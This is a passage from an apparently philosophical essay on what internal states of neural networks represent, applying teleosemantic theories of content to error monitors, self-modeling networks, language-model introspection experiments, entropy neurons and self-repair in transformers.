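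Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, make such verdicts hard to accept. In Bergman's description, one of their brain states sends them up a hill to look at red sunsets, which happens to keep them away from their predators. The state spread because it kept them safe, so a consumer-based theory implies that it represents the absence of predators, even though red triggers it. The difficulty monitor is similar, since it is triggered by clutter and dim light rather than by anything about the network.

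Consumer-based contents also tend to become too specific. Neander's example is a male hoverfly that chases females. Only females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs contributed to his ancestors' success, so he seems to misrepresent whenever he chases an infertile one. Papineau's remedy is to count only what the consumer does on its own. For the classifier, that would plausibly limit the content to the label being wrong and exclude everything else that had to go right later. Bergman doubts that the remedy works for the frog, because no other part of the frog makes sure that the insects aren't poisonous.

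### What the monitor responds to

Neander's informational theory has a more natural result for the difficulty monitor. The mechanism that produces its flags responds to clutter and dim light, so the flags represent clutter and dim light, and all 50 are true. The conflict monitor's mechanism responds to conflict between earlier activations, so its flags are about the network. Even its 10 "false alarms" are true, because the conflict was present although the label was right.

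However, the theory has trouble with the relay problem. The frog's retinal state is an even closer cause than the speck, and Bergman reports that several critics think Neander failed to exclude it. Goldstein and Levinstein apply an account like Neander's to a network trained on a game and conclude that its states represent the game environment. That conclusion is justified only if something excludes the earlier activations that carry information about the game. Without such a restriction, the panda state would also represent earlier layers, and self-representation would occur throughout trained networks.

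Shea uses a different test, by which an internal state represents the conditions that play a causal role in stabilising the behaviour, regardless of how the state came to correlate with them. By this test, the panda state represents pandas, and both error monitors represent the network's errors.

Bergman adopts Manolo Martínez's way of measuring what the two camps disagree about. A state with a high content is true less often than one with a low content, but more useful when it is true. In the earlier classifier with two labels, a flag from the difficulty monitor lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.6. If the flag means that the picture is hard, it is always true, and lowering the confidence reduces the loss by about 0.56 on average. If it means that the label is wrong, it is true only 40% of the time, but lowering the confidence in those cases reduces the loss by about 2.08. The training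 history contains both facts, and it is unclear why one should matter more for content than the other.

### The property that explains the rest

Artiga also proposes a solution to the vertical problem. We collect the properties that an explanation of the consumer's success has to mention, then choose the one that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's prey is small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. Honeybees collect water to cool their nests. On this account, their state represents water, because being H₂O explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools.

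What the error monitors represent depends on which facts we include when explaining why lower confidence helped. If the wrong label is enough to explain it, the monitors represent that the label is wrong. If the explanation must also mention the difficulty of the picture and the conflict in the network, the monitors seem to represent the difficulty, because it helps explain both the conflict and the error, and neither of them explains it. In that case, even the conflict monitor would represent the task.

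Errors that originate in the network suggest instead that the state represents the network. If the classifier never learned to tell pandas from skunks, this gap explains both the conflict and the wrong label, even on clear pictures. Real errors presumably come from both the pictures and the network. Artiga accepts a slightly disjunctive content for real dragonflies, which also eat aphids and leafhoppers. The conflict monitor may need one too, namely "a hard picture or a gap in what the network has learned".

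### Where learning is heading

A state's content may depend more on its future than on its past. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2021) holds that a representation's content is whatever it would probably come to indicate better if error-correcting learning revised it. So someone who still confuses claret with Burgundy can already have a concept of claret, if practice would make that concept indicate claret more reliably.

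Suppose the classifier's error output relies on difficulty, with a readout of 0.3, and the conflict signal has just become available. Further training will move the readouts towards −0.1 for difficulty and 0.67 for conflict, which will make the output a better guide to the network's errors. On a forward-looking theory, the output would already represent those errors before this training. If the training pictures never separate difficulty from conflict, learning won't separate them either, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

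But Buckner's own restrictions rule this monitor out. Buckner sets aside supervised learning because its ready-made answers presuppose what a theory of content should explain, and the error monitor depends on correct labels from people. The two-weight monitor does better on this point, since its target is one of the network's own activations. But the theory is about whole agents, and it denies this kind of content to a frog that can never learn to ignore pellets. A frozen network resembles that frog because its monitor doesn't change, however many false alarms it raises.

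The theory also suggests an experiment. Low-ranking chimpanzees tend to take food that a dominant rival can't see, and researchers disagree about whether they represent *seeing* or just the rival's line of gaze. Buckner proposes that an animal that represents seeing should be able to learn to use an open-ended variety of other cues to it. Similarly, an engineer could continue training the classifier on pictures for which difficulty is no longer correlated with error, and check whether the monitor learns to use new cues. It probably would, but gradient descent would do the same for any output trained to predict errors, so this flexibility would belong more to the training procedure than to the network.

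### Reading content off an algorithm

If an algorithm is simple enough, its update rule shows fairly directly which facts shaped a representation. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that produces word embeddings. According to Umeå University's 2023 announcement of a talk with the same title, the test case is Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) describes Word2Vec's training as predicting several likely neighbours of a word. Words with similar neighbours get similar embeddings because the network has only a few dimensions in which to group them.

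In one basic version, the network gives word *c* a probability *p*(*c*) of appearing near word *w*. Averaged over the text, a gradient step moves the embedding of *w* in the direction

Σ (*f*(*c*) − *p*(*c*)) · **o**(*c*)

where the sum runs over all words *c*, *f*(*c*) is the actual share of *w*'s neighbours that are *c*, and **o**(*c*) is the list of numbers that the output layer uses for *c*. If "bamboo" makes up 3% of the words near "panda" and the network predicts 1%, the embedding of "panda" moves towards the output layer's numbers for "bamboo". The push stops when the prediction reaches 3%. What pandas eat affects the embedding only through what people write. If writers had always put "eucalyptus" next to "panda", the embedding would have followed the writers.

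This fits Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Mallory classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, and distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent.

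By the same method, the two-weight monitor clearly represents the network's own activation. Its update depends on *y* − *a*, so that activation plays the role that neighbouring words play in Word2Vec. The error monitor's update depends on whether the classifier's label matches a person's, so it would represent a relation between the two labels. By contrast, a language model's embedding of the word "network" could be entirely about text, not the model itself.

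Most hidden states are harder to interpret this way because no term in the loss compares them with anything. A hidden unit usually affects the loss through many later units, which may use it in different ways. Applying a consumer-based theory would require first identifying these later units, which are the hidden unit's consumers.

### Living with several contents

Perhaps we don't have to choose between network and task. Bergman suggests that philosophers can't agree on what the frog's state represents because it has several contents. Bergman first defended this by comparing it to vague words such as "bald", which are useful without a sharp boundary, but later decided that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon.

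The later version gives each state an "indeterminacy profile", the set of all contents whose conditions the state meets. Each content sets its own standard of correctness. When the conflict monitor flags a dim picture that the network labels correctly, the flag could be correct about the picture and the conflict but incorrect about the label. The monitor then represents both the task and the network.

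Scientists usually attribute just one content to a state. Bergman explains this as convenient shorthand, borrowing from Frances Egan's view that such attributions are practical tools. Someone who wants to know why frogs thrive will say that a frog's visual state represents an insect, while someone who studies how frogs process images will say that it represents a speck. An engineer could likewise say "hard picture" when improving the training data and "probable error" when deciding which labels to check by hand. To predict how the monitor will behave with another network, the engineer needs to know what the monitor correlates with, but doesn't need to decide which content is the true one.

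Heemskerk (2025) argues against Egan that content is genuinely explanatory in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. That is compatible with Bergman's profiles, which are meant to describe something real. Hacohen (2024) goes further than Bergman, arguing that naturalistic theories can't single out one content without subjective considerations, and that such considerations therefore help determine what neural states represent. If the same is true of artificial networks, training alone can't make a state represent the network instead of the task.

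Unlimited tolerance would bring back the relay problem. On Bergman's basic theory, the image on the frog's retina is a candidate content, though Bergman leaves open whether to accept it. The equivalents in a network are earlier activations, so every panda state would have some content about its own network. Holding the state fixed, as Artiga recommends, removes that content from the panda state and leaves it in a monitor trained to predict *a*. But this method can't always settle whether a monitor represents difficulty or error. An engineer can accept that uncertainty, but anyone who holds that a state is conscious only if it represents itself needs to say whether it is enough for the state to be one of several things it represents.

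## Networks trained to predict their own states

A self-directed function is easiest to defend when the loss itself compares an output with one of the network's own states, as in the two-weight monitor. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained larger networks in this way. They gave classifiers extra outputs that had to predict the activations of a hidden layer, while the usual outputs named a handwritten digit, the object in a small photograph or the mood of a film review. The loss was

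*L* = *k*₁ · (classification loss) + *k*₂ · average of (*â* − *a*)²

where *a* is a hidden activation, *â* is the network's prediction of it, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how much each task counts.

Self-prediction made the networks simpler. Premakumar and colleagues trained every version ten times and removed the extra outputs before comparing it with an ordinary classifier, so that both had the same structure. The final layer's weights varied less, and the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses, was lower. In most cases, weighting self-prediction more heavily made the networks simpler still. Accuracy hardly changed on digits and photographs, and rose slightly on reviews. In the two smallest digit networks, however, the heaviest weightings on self-prediction ruined classification.

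Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network trained to predict itself also learns to be predictable, which makes it harder to say what the predictions are for.

### Describing a state or changing it

The loss falls whether the prediction moves towards the state or the state moves towards the prediction. Suppose that training can now change *a* in the monitor as well, because *a* comes from an input of 1 through a trainable weight *c* = 2. As before, *u* = *v* = 0.5, so the prediction *y* is 0.5 while *a* is 2. The loss ½(*y* − *a*)² changes at a rate of −1.5 with *y* and +1.5 with *a*, so gradient descent pushes *y* up as hard as it pushes *a* down. The loss therefore doesn't settle whether *y* describes what *a* is, like an inventory, or specifies what *a* should be, like a shopping list in Anscombe's example.

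The gradient on *c* combines +1.5 from the path through the target and −0.375 from the path through the monitor, which takes *a* as its input. The total is 1.125, so the next step lowers *a*. A stop-gradient on the target leaves only the −0.375, and the next step raises *a* instead. Raising *a* doesn't make it easier to predict. A step of size 0.1 on *c* alone would raise the loss from 1.125 to about 1.17, because the target grows along with the prediction. To keep training from changing *a*, an engineer needs a second stop-gradient where *a* enters the monitor.

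Premakumar and colleagues let the gradient reach both the prediction and its target, and they note that there was no prior reason to expect the optimiser to change one rather than the other. Repeating their experiment with a stop-gradient on the target would show how much of the simplification came from states moving towards predictions. Their ordinary classifiers had no extra task, so perhaps any demanding second task would have simplified the networks. A control network with a different extra task of the same size, such as predicting another network's activations, would help test this.

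In the digit networks, the extra outputs took as input the layer they had to predict, so in principle they could have copied it. In the monitor, copying means *u*·*v* = 1, which makes the total gradient on *c*, (*u*·*v* − 1)²·*c*, equal to zero. Training therefore changes the state only while the description of it is inaccurate.

There is a good case that the extra outputs have the function of matching the hidden layer. The hidden activations may also have gained the function of being predictable, since training shaped them partly to be predictable, but being predictable isn't the same as representing something. The predictions probably don't direct the activations either, because in the finished network each prediction comes after the activation it concerns, and nothing in the network uses the prediction. The optimiser brought the predictions and activations closer together during training,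 so any regulating function seems to belong to the network and optimiser as a whole, as with the error signal in backpropagation.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares training with and without the stop-gradient in networks that learn to predict their own next hidden state as they process a sequence. On a collection of simple stories, removing the stop-gradient from the target lowered the prediction losses by about 0.02 but did not improve what linear probes could predict from the hidden states. We would expect this small fall in loss if the states had become easier to predict without becoming more informative. On a number puzzle and a path-finding task, the stop-gradient was essential for high accuracy.

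### Agents with a model of their own attention

A system can regulate a state more directly if it uses its prediction of that state while acting. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, one of Premakumar's co-authors, has developed a theory of awareness in which the brain regulates its own attention this way. *The attention schema theory* argues that attention is so complex and variable that a brain needs an internal model, an "attention schema", to control it efficiently. Such a model could also predict behaviour. For example, someone on a diet who understands how attention works knows not to stand next to the desserts at a party.

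In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano tested an attention schema in an agent that learned by reinforcement to follow a ball in a noisy scene and catch it with a paddle. According to *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), they compared agents with and without a schema hard-wired to encode the position and extent of the agent's spotlight of attention. Premakumar and colleagues cite this study among those in which a schema improved an agent's control of its attention.

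The programmers wired in the schema's link to the spotlight, so learning can't explain why the schema carries information about the spotlight. Learning can explain only how the agent came to use that information, as with the brain state of Dretske's rat.

The 2024 study tested whether an agent could learn to track its attention without a hard-wired schema. The agent had additional resources with no assigned content, and it learned to use them to track its attention better. If the reward depended only on the ball and paddle, the agent learned this tracking only because it helped catch the ball, not because the tracking itself was rewarded.

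Since the spotlight usually follows the ball, a state that tracks one will carry information about the other. The agent's task may still help determine which one the state represents. Suppose the ball is at position 7, the spotlight is at position 4, and the agent's commands specify how far to move the spotlight. The right command is +3, which the agent can't work out from the ball's position alone. If training strengthened a state's connection to such commands because the state matched the spotlight's position, a consumer-based theorist can say that the state represents the agent's own attention. The best test would use trials in which the spotlight is no longer on the ball.

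*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes an image-processing network with a recurrent module that receives the network's attention scores, learns to predict their final state, and edits them before they reach it. The control networks have attention but no schema. The module's prediction can therefore come true partly because the network changed its attention. Training rewards the match either way, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that the module describes attention rather than controlling it.

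### Predicting one's own answers

Language models make it easier to keep the target fixed, because developers can record a model's behaviour as text before training it to predict that behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models, for example, what the second character of their response would be if they were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model's actual continuation is "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". No gradient passes back through the recorded letter, so the label acts as a stop-gradient. Training can still change the model's behaviour, because the same weights produce both the predictions and the behaviour.

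Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such examples, then tested it on kinds of prompts left out of training, using questions about the same properties. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. GPT-4o could have improved by learning general patterns in its answers, without using its internal states, so they also trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

A model usually predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model trained to predict that behaviour did. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained to predict Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama trained to predict GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap: GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage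 points.

Self-prediction training might also have made the models more predictable, as it apparently did the classifiers. Binder and colleagues tested for this by resampling the prompts so that the models' answers were about as varied before and after training, and the results held.

Two further results suggest that the predictions depend on something inside the model. The training labels gave only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also became better at predicting how often they would give other answers. On one task, a model's average error in these probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training, while a different model trained to predict the first model's behaviour had an error of 21.3. In another experiment, training GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its behaviour, but this training included no new self-predictions. On prompts where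 GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with middle layers computing the answer "Fuji" and later layers extracting the "u". If so, training rewarded a connection from the state that carries the answer to an output about that answer. The label is the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct, so if the model would wrongly choose B in a multiple-choice question, training rewards it for predicting B rather than the correct option. A consumer-based theorist therefore has good reason to say that, in this use, the state represents what the model would answer. This content is somewhat like the second content that Carruthers gives to perceptual states, except that here the state has actually been used in this way.

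*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that introspection requires both privileged access, which an outside observer lacks, and a second-order computation about the model's own processing. Self-simulation could provide privileged access without much second-order computation. In the tests the paper examines, a linear probe on the input embeddings did as well as the model, which suggests that some apparent introspection requires only the wording of the prompt.

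The ability that Binder and colleagues trained was also narrow. The models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, and showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a challenge would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

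*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on claims about how their behaviour would change under altered conditions helped both models with new cases, including prompts from a different source. But a model trained on the same claims about the other model did equally well.

Two models can reach the same accuracy by different methods, so a tie like this doesn't prove that the self-trained model ignored its internal states. For example, a person and their doctor might predict the person's headaches equally well, the person by feeling them coming on and the doctor by keeping records. The comparison tests whether the model needed privileged access, but to decide a state's function, we need to know which method training strengthened.

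### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Other researchers have trained models to report why they choose as they do. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by training them on 5,000 choices for 100 characters, such as a choice between flats for Macbeth. A random number between −100 and 100 set how much each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, counted for each character. These numbers never appeared in the training data.

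The two models could already report the weightings behind their choices, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between reported and actual weightings. Without preference training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want can't explain the reports. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training on reports about all 100 characters also improved reports about choices that the preference training had never covered. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

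But the models were trained to report the weightings that the researchers had tried to instil, not those that the models ended up using. The two were close, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, so basing reports on the model's actual preferences would usually have lowered the loss. It would have raised the loss wherever the model had failed to learn its intended preference. The training thus rewarded tracking the actual preferences only insofar as they predicted the intended ones.

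Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Preference training may have produced two separate dispositions, one to choose in a certain way and another to describe the choice correctly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a common cause of the choices and the descriptions. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices. At step 1,000, its choices correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated poorly with its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

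Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which of the newly trained components mattered for choosing and for reporting. The similarity between the two sets of measurements averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38, while in the inaccurate ones choosing depended most on layer 49. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices share a cause, but not that training produced that shared cause to make reports accurate, because the loss didn't include reports.

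In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) included self-reports in the loss, training Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint at the end of a question, were removed. The labels described the model before training and stayed fixed. A penalty discouraged the model from changing its behaviour, but its behaviour drifted anyway. In test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation surprisingly fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old model better.

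The explanations and the behaviour also shared internal causes. Guo and colleagues transplanted activations from one prompt to another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across layers and positions, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty.

Theories of content differ on what these explanations are about. The loss fell when an explanation matched the *old* model's behaviour, so a strict consumer-based theory implies that the explanations are about the old model and are false when they fit the current one instead. A producer-based theorist would point out that the mechanism responds to the model's current behaviour. Training seems to have made the mechanism depend on current behaviour because that behaviour was a reliable guide to the labels.

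In another experiment, Guo and colleagues used the current model as the target, regenerating the labels at every step so that a chosen share agreed with its behaviour. The explanations tracked current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed, and their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. The two-weight monitor doesn't predict such a threshold, since any positive correlation would produce some readout.

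The model could also explain new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then explained its answers with 90.5% accuracy on those nonsense questions and 79.8% on nonsense questions it had never seen.

### Reading activations

Reports about behaviour do not show which internal state they depend on, so some researchers train models to report on activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) froze a target model and trained either a copy of it or a different model to explain it. In one task, the explainer received a direction in the target's activations as input and had to describe what text activates that direction. In the others, it had to predict how changing the target's activations or prompt would affect the target's output.

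Explainer models usually did best at explaining models similar to themselves. When activations in Qwen3-8B were changed, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact effect in 64.0% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 54.1%. When hints were removed, Qwen3-8B predicted the effect in 83.4% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 58.1%. Training explainers on descriptions of some directions also helped them describe whole activations and directions left out of training.

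How similar the explainer is to its target may matter more than whether they are the same model. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions by a copy of it scored 76.2 out of 100, and descriptions by the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The explainer also receives the activation from outside, so training rewards it for putting a supplied state into words, not for monitoring a state that occurs in its own processing.

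Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, came closer to monitoring. They added a concept's activation pattern while a model processed one of ten sentences, and trained the model to identify that sentence. They chose the sentence at random, so the words gave no clue. A one-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the ability transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger alteration. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. This is weak evidence of transfer because chance was 50%, although some settings reached 100%. The model may have learned to detect anomalies, which wouldn't help it report its ordinary states.

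In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report the activation of a single neuron at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated highly with the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often did not match the new one, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other signals, which the researchers call "causal bypass".

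Competition between signals could explain this. Suppose a clue from the text always equals the neuron's activation, while the neuron's own signal reaches the output at a tenth of that strength. Gradient descent starting with zero weight on both signals would then give the clue about 99% of the influence on the report and the neuron about 1%. The training target is the neuron's activation, but the loss depends only on how closely the report matches it, not on which signal the report uses.

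Tang and colleagues therefore replaced the neuron's value at random on some training examples and required the model to report the replacement. The clue from the text is wrong on those examples, so the model can lower the loss on all of them only by using the neuron's value. This training made the reports follow the neuron much more closely and improved reports of natural activations on unfamiliar kinds of text. It builds Sober's test into the training history, which now includes cases where the neuron's activation doesn't match its usual correlates.

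To keep training from changing the values the model had to report, the researchers also tried switching off the newly trained weights while the model processed the text and switching them on only for the report. After ordinary fine-tuning, these models still reported natural values well, but when those values were replaced, their reports followed the new ones no better than chance. For many neurons, the weights seem to need changing where the activation occurs before later parts of the model can read it. In the successful models, the weight changes suggest that training left the neuron's activation alone and sent a copy of it along a separate channel, making the state easier to report without simplifying it.

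The reports generalised to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such a report may directly translate the neuron's activation without also representing it as the model's own. The report can still have a self-directed function, because the two-weight monitor has one and is also a direct translation. But the function covers only the neurons whose activations the model learned to report, and does not give the model a general capacity to represent its own states.

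## Self-information that no training target asked for

The loss that trains a language model usually compares its output with text or judges' preferences, not with the model's own activations, so it does not directly reward the model for representing itself. A state that tracks the model could still be left over from its random starting weights, be a by-product of other processing, or carry information that training put to use. Researchers have closely studied three candidates: neurons that adjust a model's confidence, later layers that compensate when an earlier one is missing, and models' reports of states planted in them.

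### Neurons that lower a model's confidence

At its last step, a language model turns its final hidden state into a score for every token. It divides the state by a measure of its size, an operation called LayerNorm, and multiplies the result by a matrix. The wider the gaps between the scores, the more confident the prediction. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which sit in the last layer and hardly affect any score directly. (The entropy of a prediction is high when it spreads its probability over many tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.)

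GPT-2 Small's final state has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no direct effect on the scores the unembedding matrix produces. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the state larger, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

Suppose the final state has length 3 and the top token leads its only rival by 4 points, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. An entropy neuron adds 4 units at right angles to the state, so the length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5. The lead shrinks to three fifths, or 2.4 points, and the probability falls to 91.7%. The loss rises by about 0.07 if the top token is correct and falls by 1.53, from 4.02 to 2.49, if the rival is correct. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 4.3% of such cases.

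On real text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues held LayerNorm's divisor fixed and estimated that about 80% of entropy neurons' effect passes through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed all LayerNorm from GPT-2 models and confirmed that the neurons work mainly through it. However, with the top three neurons disabled, models with and without LayerNorm had the same average entropy but still differed in loss by about 0.06. Losing these neurons therefore doesn't fully explain why the models without LayerNorm are overconfident.

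### Why lower loss would favour them

If a number *s* multiplies all the scores, the loss on one prediction changes with *s* at the rate

∂*L*/∂*s* = (*L* − *H*) / *s*

where *H* is the prediction's entropy. Entropy is the loss the model would average if its own probabilities were right. When the actual loss is higher than that on average, the model is overconfident, and gradient descent lowers *s*. It stops when the two averages match. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports such a match at the end of pre-training in four OLMo 2 models and eight Pythia models.

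An entropy neuron lowers *s* only on tokens where it is active. Roughly, training should strengthen its outgoing weights if the model is overconfident on those tokens and weaken them if it is underconfident. So there is a good case that such a neuron exists because it is active where the model would otherwise be too confident, and that overconfidence is partly a fact about the model.

Stolfo and colleagues give a different reason to think these neurons are useful. The neurons have unusually large weights, which weight decay would have shrunk if the gradient had not kept them large. This is fairly good evidence that the neurons lower the loss, but it doesn't show what information they use to do so.

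### Tracking confidence or only changing it

An entropy neuron could lower the network's confidence without carrying information about how confident the network was beforehand, so we need to know what activates it.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model became much more confident during the repetition, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons they studied changed substantially. Preventing the strongest neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on natural text with short repeated phrases.

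The neuron's activity depended on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text. When the researchers made the main induction head attend only to the first token, as idle heads often do, the neuron's activity fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, it fell only to about 8. That average doesn't indicate which token should come next, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that induction is happening.

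Such a signal could be about what the network is doing or about the repetition in the text. Adding the averaged output while the text was *not* repeating had little effect on the neuron, so the head's signal isn't enough by itself. An engineer could train another copy on text in which repeated passages always continue as before, so that high confidence during repetition is justified. If training uses the signal to correct overconfidence, no neuron in this copy should learn to lower confidence whenever text repeats.

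Other states track confidence but hardly change it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's hidden states at layer 21 lie along a curve, ordered by the entropy of its next prediction. Pushing the post-trained model's states along this curve barely changed the entropy, but pushing them along the states that track how surprising the latest token was did change it. The entropy curve may be a by-product, since the prediction is computed from these hidden states and so the two must be related.

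Training produces at least some of these relationships. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how sharply the path of hidden states in Pythia-2.8B bends from one token to the next. This curvature came to predict next-token entropy during training, and the relationship kept getting stronger. The checkpoints don't show whether later layers use this information.

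Any function that entropy neurons have probably comes from pre-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, although the two differ in confidence. Training probably recruited the signal that drives these neurons, but it is still unclear whether it recruited information about the network or about repeated text.

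### When later layers compensate for a missing one

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than the part's normal contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then sometimes contributed more to the answer, and late layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these changes restored about 70% of what the answer's score had lost.

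Later layers can respond in this way only if their activations depend on what earlier layers did. On an etiological theory, they have the function of standing in for missing parts only if doing so lowered the loss during training.

An earlier proposal was that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random activations during training. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks a component, which would make backups useful during training. If this "natural dropout" happens often enough, training could favor compensation after all.

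Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give reasons to doubt that it is. They removed individual attention heads on ordinary text and found that compensation was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Some of it came from LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the final state smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the remaining scores grow. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes LayerNorm's multiplier 2% larger. The score changes by

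0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

instead of −0.5. On average, this effect made up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution. It follows from the arithmetic of LayerNorm, so no weights had to learn it.

Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. Suppose the head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This makes the neuron look like a backup, although it has only stopped subtracting.

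### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength *λ* of the signal in those neurons from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it favours neither answer, to −1, the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution *E* of a later component to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

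*E*(*λ*) = own + *γ* · *λ*

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and *γ* measures how it responds to the signal. Suppose "own" is 1 and *γ* is −2. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, which counts against the verdict, and +1 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, though someone who measured only these two might think it had begun to compensate for the missing signal.

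A component that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked in this task. That is much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so its share probably varies between tasks and methods.

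Layers also oppose each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote on nearly every token. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

Patrawala and colleagues also examined training checkpoints, which is rare in this literature. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern of this kind 5% of the way through training, but the pattern had begun to appear by 21% and kept growing despite weight decay. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layers remove those that don't fit the context. If so, training led the network to use information about what the previous layer had just done. This can't explain all compensation, because GPT-2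 compensates without showing the pattern.

GPT-2 Small's best-known backups are attention heads that copy a name when the three heads that usually do so are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by how much they seemed to matter. In the intact model, a backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. Ranking heads instead by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

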